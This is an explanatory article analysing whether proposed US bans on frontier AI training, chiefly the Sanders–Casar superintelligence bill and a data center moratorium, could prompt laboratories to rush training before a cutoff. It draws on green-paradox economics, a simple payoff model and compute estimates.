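# Pre-ban rushes to train frontier AI models before a prohibition takes effect

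## What is a pre-ban rush, and could current AI bills cause one?

A pre-ban rush is activity that people bring forward, or add, because they expect a ban. In artificial intelligence (AI), the worry is about frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (the "laboratories") build at great expense. If a law forbids training such models from a future date but exempts existing ones, a laboratory has a reason to train more models, and to train them sooner, than it had planned. No country appears to have banned frontier training, so nobody has yet observed such a rush. But several members of the US Congress proposed bans or pauses in 2026, and the dates in their bills determine how much time laboratories would have to rush.

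That definition requires the prospect of a ban to cause the rush, but laboratories race one another whether or not anyone threatens a ban. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms humans at most mental tasks. OpenAI released its newest model, Astra, the same day, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The timing was a coincidence, since OpenAI had trained Astra before Sanders announced anything. Measuring a rush would require comparing what laboratories did with what they would have done if nobody had proposed a ban, which no one can observe.

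What counts as "added" also depends on the comparison. Suppose a laboratory plans to train a model in 2028, hears that a permanent ban will start that January, and trains it in 2027 instead. The model is an extra one compared with a ban that came without warning, but only a little early compared with no ban at all. Someone who supports the ban will care mostly about the extra model. If the law only pauses training for a year or two, the early model matters less, because the laboratory could have trained it after the pause.

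### Training runs and how to measure them

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine its behaviour. A training run is the computation that produces or changes those weights. In the first large run, software compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual word, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Post-training is further training of the same model after that run. It includes reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Post-training can make an existing model much more capable, so a legislator who wants to freeze "training" has to decide whether it counts.

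The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb estimates this by multiplying the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on about 17 trillion fragments would take about 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand H100s would need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a hundred thousand would need about three days.

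A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, measured in FLOP, above which a rule applies to a model. It appeals to lawmakers because a laboratory knows how much computation a run will use before it starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. However, FLOP only loosely track ability, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as chips multiply and methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^25 would cover almost any new flagship model.

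### Where a rush can start

A ban becomes real in stages, and each stage tells laboratories something they can act on.

| Point in time | What happens | What a laboratory can do from then on |
|---|---|---|
| First rumour | Politicians or campaigners float a ban, without a text | Order chips, or move up a run it wanted anyway |
| Announcement date | Those affected first learn officially of the proposal | Plan runs around the likely terms |
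| Introduction of a bill | The wording becomes public | Design runs to finish in time, or to stay under the threshold |
| Enactment | The proposal becomes law | Spend heavily on runs that can still finish, if the ban binds only later |
| Effective date | The ban binds | Start nothing new, and use whatever the law exempts |

The notice period is the time between the announcement date and the effective date. A sixth date, the cutoff date, is the day by which a model must exist, or its training must have begun, to escape the ban. It can fall almost anywhere on this timeline. Exempting what already existed at the cutoff is called grandfathering. Weaker versions are common. For example, the European Union's AI Act gave general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 two extra years to comply.

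A laboratory rushes to beat the cutoff date for exemption, which may differ from the date the law takes effect. If a law enacted in June takes effect in December and exempts every model that exists by then, a laboratory can earn an exemption by finishing a model in those six months. If the law instead has what lawyers would call a retroactive cutoff, exempting only models that existed the previous January, before anyone had announced the law, a model trained during the notice period earns no exemption and most of the reason to hurry disappears. The incentive also depends heavily on whether the law requires training to have begun by the cutoff or the model to exist by then, because a laboratory can start a dozen training runs in an afternoon but needs much longer to finish them.

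Frontier AI laboratories have had more than three years to rush training in response to rumours of a ban. In March 2023, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching proposal in Congress comes from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. On 3 September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, promising a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. In a 14 September interview, WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced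 AI development* (2026), Casar was still promising the text "in the coming days". He and Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September, so for twenty days laboratories knew what kind of ban the bill would propose but not its exact wording.

The pause and the ban would affect a rush differently. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports from the sponsors' section-by-section summary that the pause covers systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately, which must mean on enactment, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. From then on, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

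That design has no built-in delay between enactment and effect, and no announced cutoff date. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, contains no exemption for models that predate the law, and neither does their press release. But a pause on *development* may spare finished models even without an exemption. If a laboratory completes a model the day before the president signs, it is no longer developing that model the day after. The laboratory might have to wait for permission to sell the model, since the department would have to approve advanced systems before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But it would still own a large model while competitors could not make one. Taken alone, the pause would reward a laboratory for finishing early, and the reward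 would grow with every month the department took to hire its staff.

The permanent ban works in the opposite direction. Sanders and Casar's summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also qualifies. The bill also bans some systems that fall short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, in a critical piece for the libertarian magazine Reason, lists its six "precursor" characteristics, which "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and "deploy" includes use inside the company.

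The bill would ban possessing a model with any listed trait, so a laboratory that hurried to finish one a week before enactment would have paid for a very large training run and got only a week's use from it. After that, it could not sell the model, run it for its own researchers, or keep the weights. Individuals who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with the violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a dangerous system to be made inoperative. The constitutional bar on retroactive criminal punishment would protect the earlier training, but probably not keeping the model after the law takes effect, because that is a new act.

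Sources differ on how many models the bill would prohibit. The first trait on its list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. In their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders and Casar say today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems that frontier laboratories develop now. He also cites a November 2026 estimate by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Tom's Guide reads the bill more mildly, saying it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

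These readings conflict less than they seem to. An older or smaller chatbot may well show none of the six traits, but a new flagship model, the kind a rush would produce, would have trouble avoiding the first. Schlangen opposes the bill and has an interest in making it look broad, but his argument rests on the quoted wording and the sponsors' own account of current models, and it seems right for the newest systems.

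A possession ban still leaves some gain from rushing. Until enactment, the laboratory can sell access to the model and use it for research. Afterwards, its engineers retain what they learned from the run, and the laboratory may hold smaller models that were trained on the large one's output but show none of the listed traits. Laboratories also have a reason not to test for the traits, since they may hope to argue that an untested model never displayed one. A model above 10^25 FLOP that lacks all six traits would fall under the pause alone, so its developer would keep the full reward for finishing early.

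### The data center moratorium

Six months earlier, Sanders had introduced a different kind of freeze, aimed at the data centers where laboratories train and run their models. Under the draft text of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214; U.S. Senate, 2026), the construction or upgrading of covered sites "may not commence or proceed" from the date of enactment. The bill covers sites that serve AI development or operation at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts whose equipment uses liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack of servers.

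The words "or proceed" change which developers would hurry. If the draft had only forbidden construction to *commence*, a developer could pour foundations on many plots before enactment and finish the buildings later, so one would expect a wave of groundbreaking. Because the draft also forbids work to proceed, a half-built site is worth little on the day the law passes. A developer two months from completion has a strong reason to add night shifts, while one with an empty field who takes the bill seriously has a reason to stop spending. The expectation of a ban can thus reduce activity as well as increase it, depending on how long the project would take to finish.

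Finished sites would keep running, but they could not upgrade their equipment, since the moratorium covers upgrades as well as new construction. The moratorium might not end soon, because Congress would first have to pass laws on a long list of subjects (including federal approval of AI products, job displacement, electricity bills and the climate), and one of those laws would have to expressly end it.

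The same distinction applies to training. A law that banned both starting and continuing a run would make a half-finished run nearly worthless, much like a half-finished building. The deterrent would be weaker, though, because a large run takes weeks or months, while a large data center usually takes more than a year to build. Far more training runs than buildings could therefore be finished before the deadline.

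One part of the bill might cause a small rush to export computing hardware before enactment. From then on, the government would have to block exports of hardware for AI data centers, and for training or deployment at scale, to countries without comparable laws, but chips shipped earlier would already be abroad.

### The months before enactment

Sanders has twice proposed a freeze that binds as soon as it becomes law. This removes the delay after enactment but still leaves time for a rush beforehand, because a bill's text is public long before it becomes law. The data center bill imposes no restrictions or reporting requirements until enactment. It dates from 25 March 2026. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026), which tracked the bill into late April, showed no cosponsors and no action after its referral to the Senate commerce committee. By December, laboratories and builders had known its terms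 for more than eight months.

By then, the superintelligence bill had been public for about three months, counting from the announcement. On the arithmetic above, 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly thirty times the bill's threshold. Congress could shorten the debate but not skip it. To keep a laboratory from benefiting from a rush during the debate, Congress would have to set a cutoff date in the past or forbid the laboratory to keep the models it had trained.

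Neither bill is close to passage. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reports that in November 2026 the superintelligence bill was still in committee in both chambers, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that it has not passed lapse with it. Sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce them and start the legislative process again, but every laboratory has already had the chance to read the text.

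The politics may be shifting. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, in Common Dreams, reported that Casar and Sanders wanted their bill to be a top priority if Democrats retook Congress. According to Landes, Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Afterwards Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, publicly called for the pause, a federal regulator and the permanent ban. Landes doubts that the party would stay united behind 20-year prison terms, and notes that Senate procedure remains an obstacle even for a majority.

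Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. In an interview released on 11 November, which Reason quotes, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, and said it might attract some Republicans. When asked how the ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which by Schlangen's count uses the term once, without defining it. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had proposed a similar idea in late September. His planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, and the same agency would license training and deployment, as Stan reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). At that point, Khanna had shared only a summary of the bill.

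A narrow ban of this sort would also change what laboratories rush to do. Ordinary training by human engineers would stay legal, so a laboratory would have little reason to bring it forward. It might instead speed up automated research while that was still allowed, and the question would then be whether it could keep the resulting models.

Other proposals are less likely to cause a rush. The Great American AI Act would regulate AI rather than ban it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override state laws. In the United Kingdom, a private member's bill would prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors, but the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law.

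The bills currently give laboratories only a weak reason to hurry, because few people can expect them to pass soon. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He can veto any ban, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. His term runs until 20 January 2029. If supporters of a ban have to wait for his successor, laboratories will have had more than 28 months' warning from the September 2026 announcement, even if the ban takes effect as soon as the new president signs it.

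## Why would a lab speed up instead of holding back?

Twenty-eight months is long enough to train several extra models, but hurrying costs money and the ban may never take effect. Whether hurrying is profitable depends on five quantities. The first, q, is the probability that the ban takes effect. R is the scarcity rent on an exempt model, the extra profit from owning a kind of model that others are no longer allowed to make. K is the extra cost of finishing early, such as the premium for chips at short notice or the revenue lost by taking chips away from paying customers. If the ban takes effect, r is the probability that lawmakers withdraw the exemption. The laboratory would then also lose W, the part of the run's ordinary cost that it had expected to recover from sales.

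The laboratory pays K whatever happens. It earns R only if the ban takes effect and the exemption survives, and it loses W only if the ban takes effect and the exemption does not. Rushing therefore pays when

q(1 − r)R > K + qrW

For example, suppose q is 0.3, R is $20 billion, K is $2 billion and W is $3 billion. If the exemption is certain to survive (r = 0), the expected gain is $6 billion and the expected cost is $2 billion. As r rises, the expected gain shrinks and the expected cost grows. Both are about $2.5 billion when r is roughly 0.58, and rushing loses money on average at any higher r.

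With the same dollar figures, one can also ask how likely the ban must be before rushing pays.

| Probability that the exemption is withdrawn (r) | Probability of a ban above which rushing pays (q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.8 | Rushing never pays |

A secure exemption makes even an unlikely ban worth preparing for. But once r passes about 0.78, a laboratory should not rush even if it is certain the ban will come. The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on possession pushes r close to 1 for any model with one of the listed traits, and a retroactive cutoff would have a similar effect. For models that the bill would only pause, r stays low, and a rush is unattractive mainly because q is low too. An executive who accepted these figures and put the bill's chances at 5% would wait, because spending $2 billion would bring an expected gain of only $1 billion.

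R is much harder to estimate than the other four. It depends on how long the ban lasts, how quickly the exempt model becomes outdated, whether the owner may keep improving it through post-training, and how many competitors also own an exempt model. R would be much smaller for a pause of a year or two than for a permanent ban.

The formula also treats rushing as a one-time decision, but a laboratory can watch the bill's progress and decide later. If a run takes three months and the ban will start a year after enactment, the laboratory can wait until Congress has voted before spending its $2 billion. A rush is therefore likely to come late in the notice period rather than at the first rumour of a ban. If the ban would take effect immediately, the rush is likely to come just before the bill reaches the president's desk.

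The calculation also leaves out several drawbacks of rushing. A laboratory may believe that an extra, hurried model is dangerous, or fear that rushing would hurt its reputation with employees and customers. In the example with r = 0, the net gain is $4 billion, so a laboratory that valued those harms at more than $4 billion would hold back. A conspicuous rush might also raise q and r by persuading Congress to pass the ban and drop the exemption. Investors and rivals can change the result too. Economists have spent almost two decades studying how investors behave in a similar situation.

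### The green paradox

Owners of oil and coal face a similar choice when governments announce future restrictions on fossil fuels. Sinn (2008) argued in *Public policies against global warming* that such announcements can speed up extraction. His reasoning starts with an owner who can sell a barrel of oil now or leave it in the ground. If oil sells for $60 and costs $10 to extract, and the interest rate is 4%, an owner who sells today and invests the $50 profit earns $2 over the next year. Leaving the barrel in the ground makes sense only if its price will rise by at least that much.

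Now suppose the government announces a carbon tax that will rise steeply over the years. Owners expect to receive less for oil sold later, so more of them sell now. The extra supply lowers today's price, people burn more oil, and emissions rise before the tax has much effect. Sinn called this the green paradox.

The effect depends on timing. A tax that took the same share of an owner's profit every year would not change the owner's choice between acting now and acting later. Sinn compares this to pistons joined by pipes, where pushing down one raises the others but pushing equally on all of them moves none. A training ban that starts in two years restricts only later training, which gives labs a reason to train sooner.

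Sinn also showed that an owner who fears expropriation extracts faster. An annual 5% risk of losing the oil field affects the owner's decision as much as an interest rate five points higher. A laboratory that may lose the right to train is in a similar position, but a later law can forbid it to keep the weights of a model it has already trained, whereas no later law can undo the extraction of oil that a company has already sold. The climate literature therefore contains little about r, which matters a great deal for AI.

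It is also less clear what a laboratory would be holding back. Oil left in the ground is still there next year, but unused chip time is lost, so laboratories already try to keep their chips busy. People who share a resource may also have nothing to bring forward, because they are already using it as fast as they can. *The End of Oil* (Kellogg, 2024) cites a groundwater study by Bruno and Hagerty (2024) that found almost no response to expected restrictions where access was open to all. A likely reason is that a farmer who saves water leaves it for the neighbours to pump. Laboratories that are already racing each other may likewise have little training they could move earlier.

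Labs have some room to speed up training. A lab may be putting off a large run until better chips arrive, or until small experiments have shown which design works best. It also uses many chips to answer customers' questions, and could move some of them to training. An expected ban makes waiting less valuable and training more urgent, so it could still produce a version of the green paradox, in which fossil fuel owners extract faster because they expect stricter climate policy.

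### The divestment effect

Expected restrictions can also reduce production before they take effect. Coal power stations and oil wells are expensive to build and take years to earn back their cost, so investors who foresee a restriction may decline to build them.

Nico Bauer and colleagues simulated both reactions together in *Divestment prevails over the green paradox* (2018). According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Coal phase-out* (2018), a release about the study, investors in the simulations began to leave coal power ten years before carbon pricing started, which cut emissions by 5–20% before the policy took effect. Some oil producers sped up, but coal use fell by much more. The researchers tried carbon prices that reached between $25 and $300 a ton by 2050, and the green paradox outweighed divestment only when pricing began very late, for example in 2050 or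 later, and at a very low level.

Those results depend on the assumption that politicians can commit to a strong policy years ahead and that investors believe them, as Paul Ekins, who co-wrote the study, has said. The assumption fits badly with AI policy in the United States, where a ban may depend on who wins the next presidential election. Investors who think a ban is unlikely will keep financing data centers.

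Kellogg's model of the world oil market is more useful for other industries because he varied the conditions to see when each effect is stronger. In his main scenario, demand for oil falls to zero over 75 years. He compared producers who foresee the whole decline with producers who always expect demand to stay at its current level. Foresight reduced total extraction by a further 4.8%, so the divestment effect was the stronger of the two. The divestment effect was larger when demand fell faster.

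He then made investments pay off immediately, which removes the reason to avoid building long-lived wells. Foresight now increased total extraction, but only by 2.3%. To get a large green paradox, he also had to lower producers' discount rates (how much they mark down future profits each year) from 9% for most producers to 3% for all of them. Extraction then rose by 11%. American shale oil lies between the extremes. Neither the deterrent to investment nor the incentive to extract early mattered much there, because output from shale wells falls by about 30% a year, which makes the investment short-lived, and producers have little reason to save oil for later.

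### What happened when policies were announced

Simulations depend on what their designers assume about producers, so researchers have also studied what producers did. In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) ran what they describe as the first empirical test of the idea. They studied the Acid Rain Program, which capped sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations. The program became law in November 1990 but did not bind the first 263 generating units, which were older and dirtier than most, until January 1995. Mine owners therefore had four years to sell coal before the cap made it harder to sell, especially if it was high in sulphur.

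If the green paradox held, coal should have become cheaper after the announcement, and the affected plants should have burned more of it and switched to dirtier grades. To test this, the researchers compared monthly coal deliveries to those plants with deliveries to same-state plants that earlier rules already constrained.

Coal's price on the spot market, where buyers purchase for prompt delivery without a long contract, was about 9% lower in 1990–1992 than in the three years before, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by roughly 40%. Yet the affected plants as a group burned no more coal than the comparison suggested they would have burned anyway. The exception was plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market, whose purchases rose by around 15% relative to the other affected plants. Despite the larger discount on high-sulphur coal, plants bought somewhat cleaner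 coal on the spot market from 1991, apparently to prepare for the cap.

The price result is less secure. The researchers had no comparison group for prices, so the recession of 1990–91 may explain part of the fall, although they allowed for the price of gas, transport costs and mine productivity. The result on quantities and the reasons Di Maria and colleagues give for it are more relevant here. Plants had an incentive to rush, but most had no easy way to act on it. Most already ran near full capacity, many had long contracts for coal, and nobody would enlarge an old power station to exploit four years of cheap fuel.

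A policy can also affect behaviour without becoming law. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions, and the Senate spent the following year on a similar proposal. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican who had helped draft the Senate proposal, withdrew his support in April 2010, the weekend before its planned unveiling. An early draft of *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2013) used his exit as a natural experiment. If traders had expected the proposal to make coal less valuable, the price of coal should have jumped when the proposal collapsed. The draft estimated a jump of $1.30 per short ton.

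The published version, *Green Expectations* (Lemoine 2017), attributes the rise to coal storage. Power companies and traders presumably had little reason to keep large stockpiles while a carbon cap looked likely, and wanted them again once it did not. Lemoine calculates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010. That is only about 0.2% of a year's American emissions, but the bill failed and never produced the reductions that would have made up for it. Similarly, if Congress debated an AI ban for years and then rejected it, the debate might lead to more frontier training than if Congress had never considered one.

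Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, question the use of Lemoine's date because the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding that same week and it is unclear when traders learned of Graham's decision. They instead used about a year and a half of data from a prediction market, in which people bet on whether the climate bill would pass. On days when the odds of passage rose, the price of oil for future delivery tended to fall. They infer that passing the bill would have raised the world's current oil consumption by 2–4%, and that the debate alone used up an extra one to three days' worth of oil.

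This is better evidence that markets react to a bill's changing prospects, but the extra consumption is calculated from prices, and prices can fall for more than one reason. Producers may be selling more now, or, as Kellogg notes, buyers may have stopped investing in machines that need oil. Studies of actual investment disagree. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, found that climate policies had reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. Adolfsen and colleagues (2024), whom Kellogg also cites, studied the response to the Paris climate agreement and reached the opposite conclusion.

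### Which effect fits AI?

A training ban would encourage a rush more than these climate policies do. A carbon price makes fossil fuel less profitable to sell, whereas a training ban would stop the supply of new models without reducing demand for AI, so models finished before the ban would become more valuable. A closer comparison would be a law that forbade new oil wells but let existing ones keep pumping. Investors would have a strong reason to finance wells that could be finished before the law took effect.

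Already having the equipment also makes it easier to speed up. A laboratory that owns or rents 100,000 chips doesn't need a bank's approval to start a training run on them. It has paid for the chips or promised to, so the remaining cost is mostly electricity and the income the chips could have earned in other uses. The finished model can bring in revenue within months, so by Kellogg's test the divestment effect should be small. Owners may even use a threatened asset more heavily. Kellogg cites an argument by McKinley (2024) that owners of power plants facing future climate policy have a reason to run them harder while they can.

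New data centers are more like coal power stations, because they are slow to build and need outside investors, who expect to recover their money over many years. A lender who fears a training ban might charge more or refuse to lend. But unlike a coal plant, a data center has another use, since it could still run exempt models for customers after a training ban. The projects most at risk would be those that only make sense for enormous training runs. Lenders would have more to fear from a construction moratorium like the one Sanders proposed in March.

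The balance therefore depends on the length of the notice period. If labs have a year or less, they will mostly use chips they already have or will soon receive. Investors' doubts about later data centers will come too late to matter, so the rush should be the stronger effect. With three or four years' notice, lenders' caution could noticeably reduce the number of chips available shortly before the ban. I would still expect a rush on balance if the exemption looked secure, because demand for running existing models would keep much of the construction going.

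Still, the power stations in the acid rain study show that a strong incentive does not necessarily produce a large response. Labs also have equipment that is already in use and contracts with customers, so a strong incentive to train before a ban does not tell us how much extra training they could fit in.

### Calls to slow down

Some heads of frontier labs say they would rather go slower. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If they mean it, the harm they see in an extra dangerous model might matter more to them than the scarcity rent.

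President Trump was unconvinced. Two days later he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. But under a ban that spared existing models, today's leading laboratories would keep their products and face no new competitors, so even a purely selfish executive might support one. A laboratory's support for a ban is therefore poor evidence that it wouldn't rush to train new models before the ban took effect.

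According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own, and Altman promised to match it. Evaluators can observe a laboratory without slowing it, and the proposals that would reduce the pace depend on other companies and governments. These commitments therefore don't include a promise to slow down while rivals continue.

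The 2023 open letter contained the same condition, calling for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key actors. Musk signed it the same month he registered xAI as a company. Wanting everyone to stop is consistent with preparing to compete in case they don't, though one can call it hypocrisy.

In the debate that followed the letter, a prominent worry was that labs would race after a pause. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that chips and methods would keep improving while large training runs were on hold, so AI could advance abruptly when the pause ended. If she is right, a temporary pause gives labs less reason to rush beforehand, because much better models would overtake the rushed ones soon after it ended. A permanent ban would not reduce the incentive to rush in this way.

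A hypothetical game between two laboratories shows why one might rush even though it would prefer that nobody did. The game uses the earlier figures, with a 30% chance of a ban and a secure exemption. A laboratory that rushes alone expects to gain $4 billion after costs. If both rush, suppose that competition cuts the scarcity rent from $20 billion to $5 billion each, so each spends $2 billion for an expected return of $1.5 billion. Suppose also that under a ban, a laboratory without an exempt model would lose $10 billion of business to a rival that had one. With a 30% chance of a ban, its expected loss is $3 billion.

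| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **This laboratory holds back** | 0 | −$3 billion |
| **This laboratory rushes** | +$4 billion | −$0.5 billion |

A lab does better by rushing whether or not its rival rushes. The rival has the same incentive, so both rush and end up half a billion dollars worse off than if both had held back. A promise to hold back would not be enough, since each lab could gain $4 billion by breaking it. If the labs could see each other's training runs, neither would fear being left behind, but each would still be tempted to be the only one with a new model unless there were a penalty for breaking the promise.

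If the exemption is less secure, with r at 0.6 instead of zero, a lab that rushes alone loses about $0.1 billion. If its rival rushes, holding back costs it an expected $1.2 billion, while rushing too costs about $1.9 billion. Each lab would then do better to hold back whatever the other did, so neither would have to trust the other.

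## How much more could be trained before a ban took effect?

How much a laboratory can train in a rush depends on how many chips it can put to work before the cutoff date, and for how long. The total is

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

For 100,000 H100-class chips, the first three terms are 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^19 operations a second. Over 90 days, that gives the earlier figure of about 3 × 10^26 operations. A million such chips would reach 3 × 10^27 in the same period and could repeat the training of GPT-4 every 14 hours.

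The 40% utilization figure is the least certain number in the calculation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for the first large run on a slightly weaker version of the H100. It assumes only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts at a task, which uses the chips less efficiently. At 10% utilization, 100,000 chips would produce less than 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A rush that consisted mostly of post-training would therefore look small in FLOP, even if it made the models much more capable.

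Denain and Wu also assume that a chip costs between $1.50 and $3 an hour to rent. At those prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, would cost $10–20 million in chip time, which many companies could afford. Renting a million chips for 90 days would cost between $3 billion and $6.5 billion.

The largest publicly known training run is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Labs now disclose little about their runs, so there may well be larger ones. Epoch also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use several times 10^27 FLOP.

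The world's largest data center as of November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, could repeat Grok 4's training in about two weeks. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July, counting a chip twice as fast as an H100 as two. SpaceXAI shares the site with other companies, including Anthropic, so no single laboratory has all of it.

The next table applies the formula to three notice periods. Its last column assumes that the number of chips grows fourfold a year. OpenAI's computing power grew at that rate in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

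| Notice period | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips | 1 million chips at first, growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 6 months | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^27 |
| 18 months | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^28 |

These are upper limits on how much training the chips could do if they were used for nothing else. The rush itself adds only the training done on chips that a laboratory moves from other work, because it would have used many of the chips for training anyway.

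### Chips a laboratory can move

Laboratories have many chips they could move to final training runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Roughly half of its computing in 2025 served users, and the rest went to research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about 10% of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The share spent on final training runs was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

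If the 10% share still held at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using an average of about 87,000 H100-equivalents for final runs. Over six months, these would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is close to the estimate for Grok 4, so the assumption seems to be of the right order of magnitude. If OpenAI moved half of its research chips to final runs, it would have 435,000 H100-equivalents on them and could do five times as much final training in the same period.

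| Notice period | Final training as usual | With half of all research chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 6 months | 5.4 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 18 months | 1.6 × 10^27 | 8.1 × 10^27 |

This table leaves out new chips. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) described another quadrupling of OpenAI's fleet in 2026 as likely. If that happened, every figure in the table would be about four times as large by the end of the year.

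Also diverting a quarter of the chips that serve users would raise the multiple from five to seven and a half. But those chips earn money, and OpenAI has around a billion users who would notice slower answers or tighter limits. A developer would lose less by diverting research chips, at least at first.

A laboratory couldn't move all of its experiment chips to large training runs for long, because it needs experiments to learn which design will work at full size. It could rely on existing results for a month or two, but after a year without experiments it would be training large models with outdated methods. The chips are also spread over many sites and come in different makes. Anthropic, for example, rents Nvidia chips alongside ones that Amazon and Google designed. Using them all in one training run would be difficult, but a laboratory could train a separate model at each site and perhaps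 end up with several exempt models.

OpenAI, at least, has had room for larger training runs for some time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that the company used less computation to train GPT-5, its 2025 flagship, than GPT-4.5, while its supply of chips kept growing. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, wrote in October 2025 that the year's advances had come largely without larger training runs, and that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, had been a major cause. Post-training is the easiest kind of training to add at short notice because it starts from a finished model.

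### Chips, power and buildings

A single laboratory can also rent chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch thinks the five largest frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a laboratory with enough money could grow quickly by outbidding other users. If every laboratory tried this at once, they would mostly drive up the price, which had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

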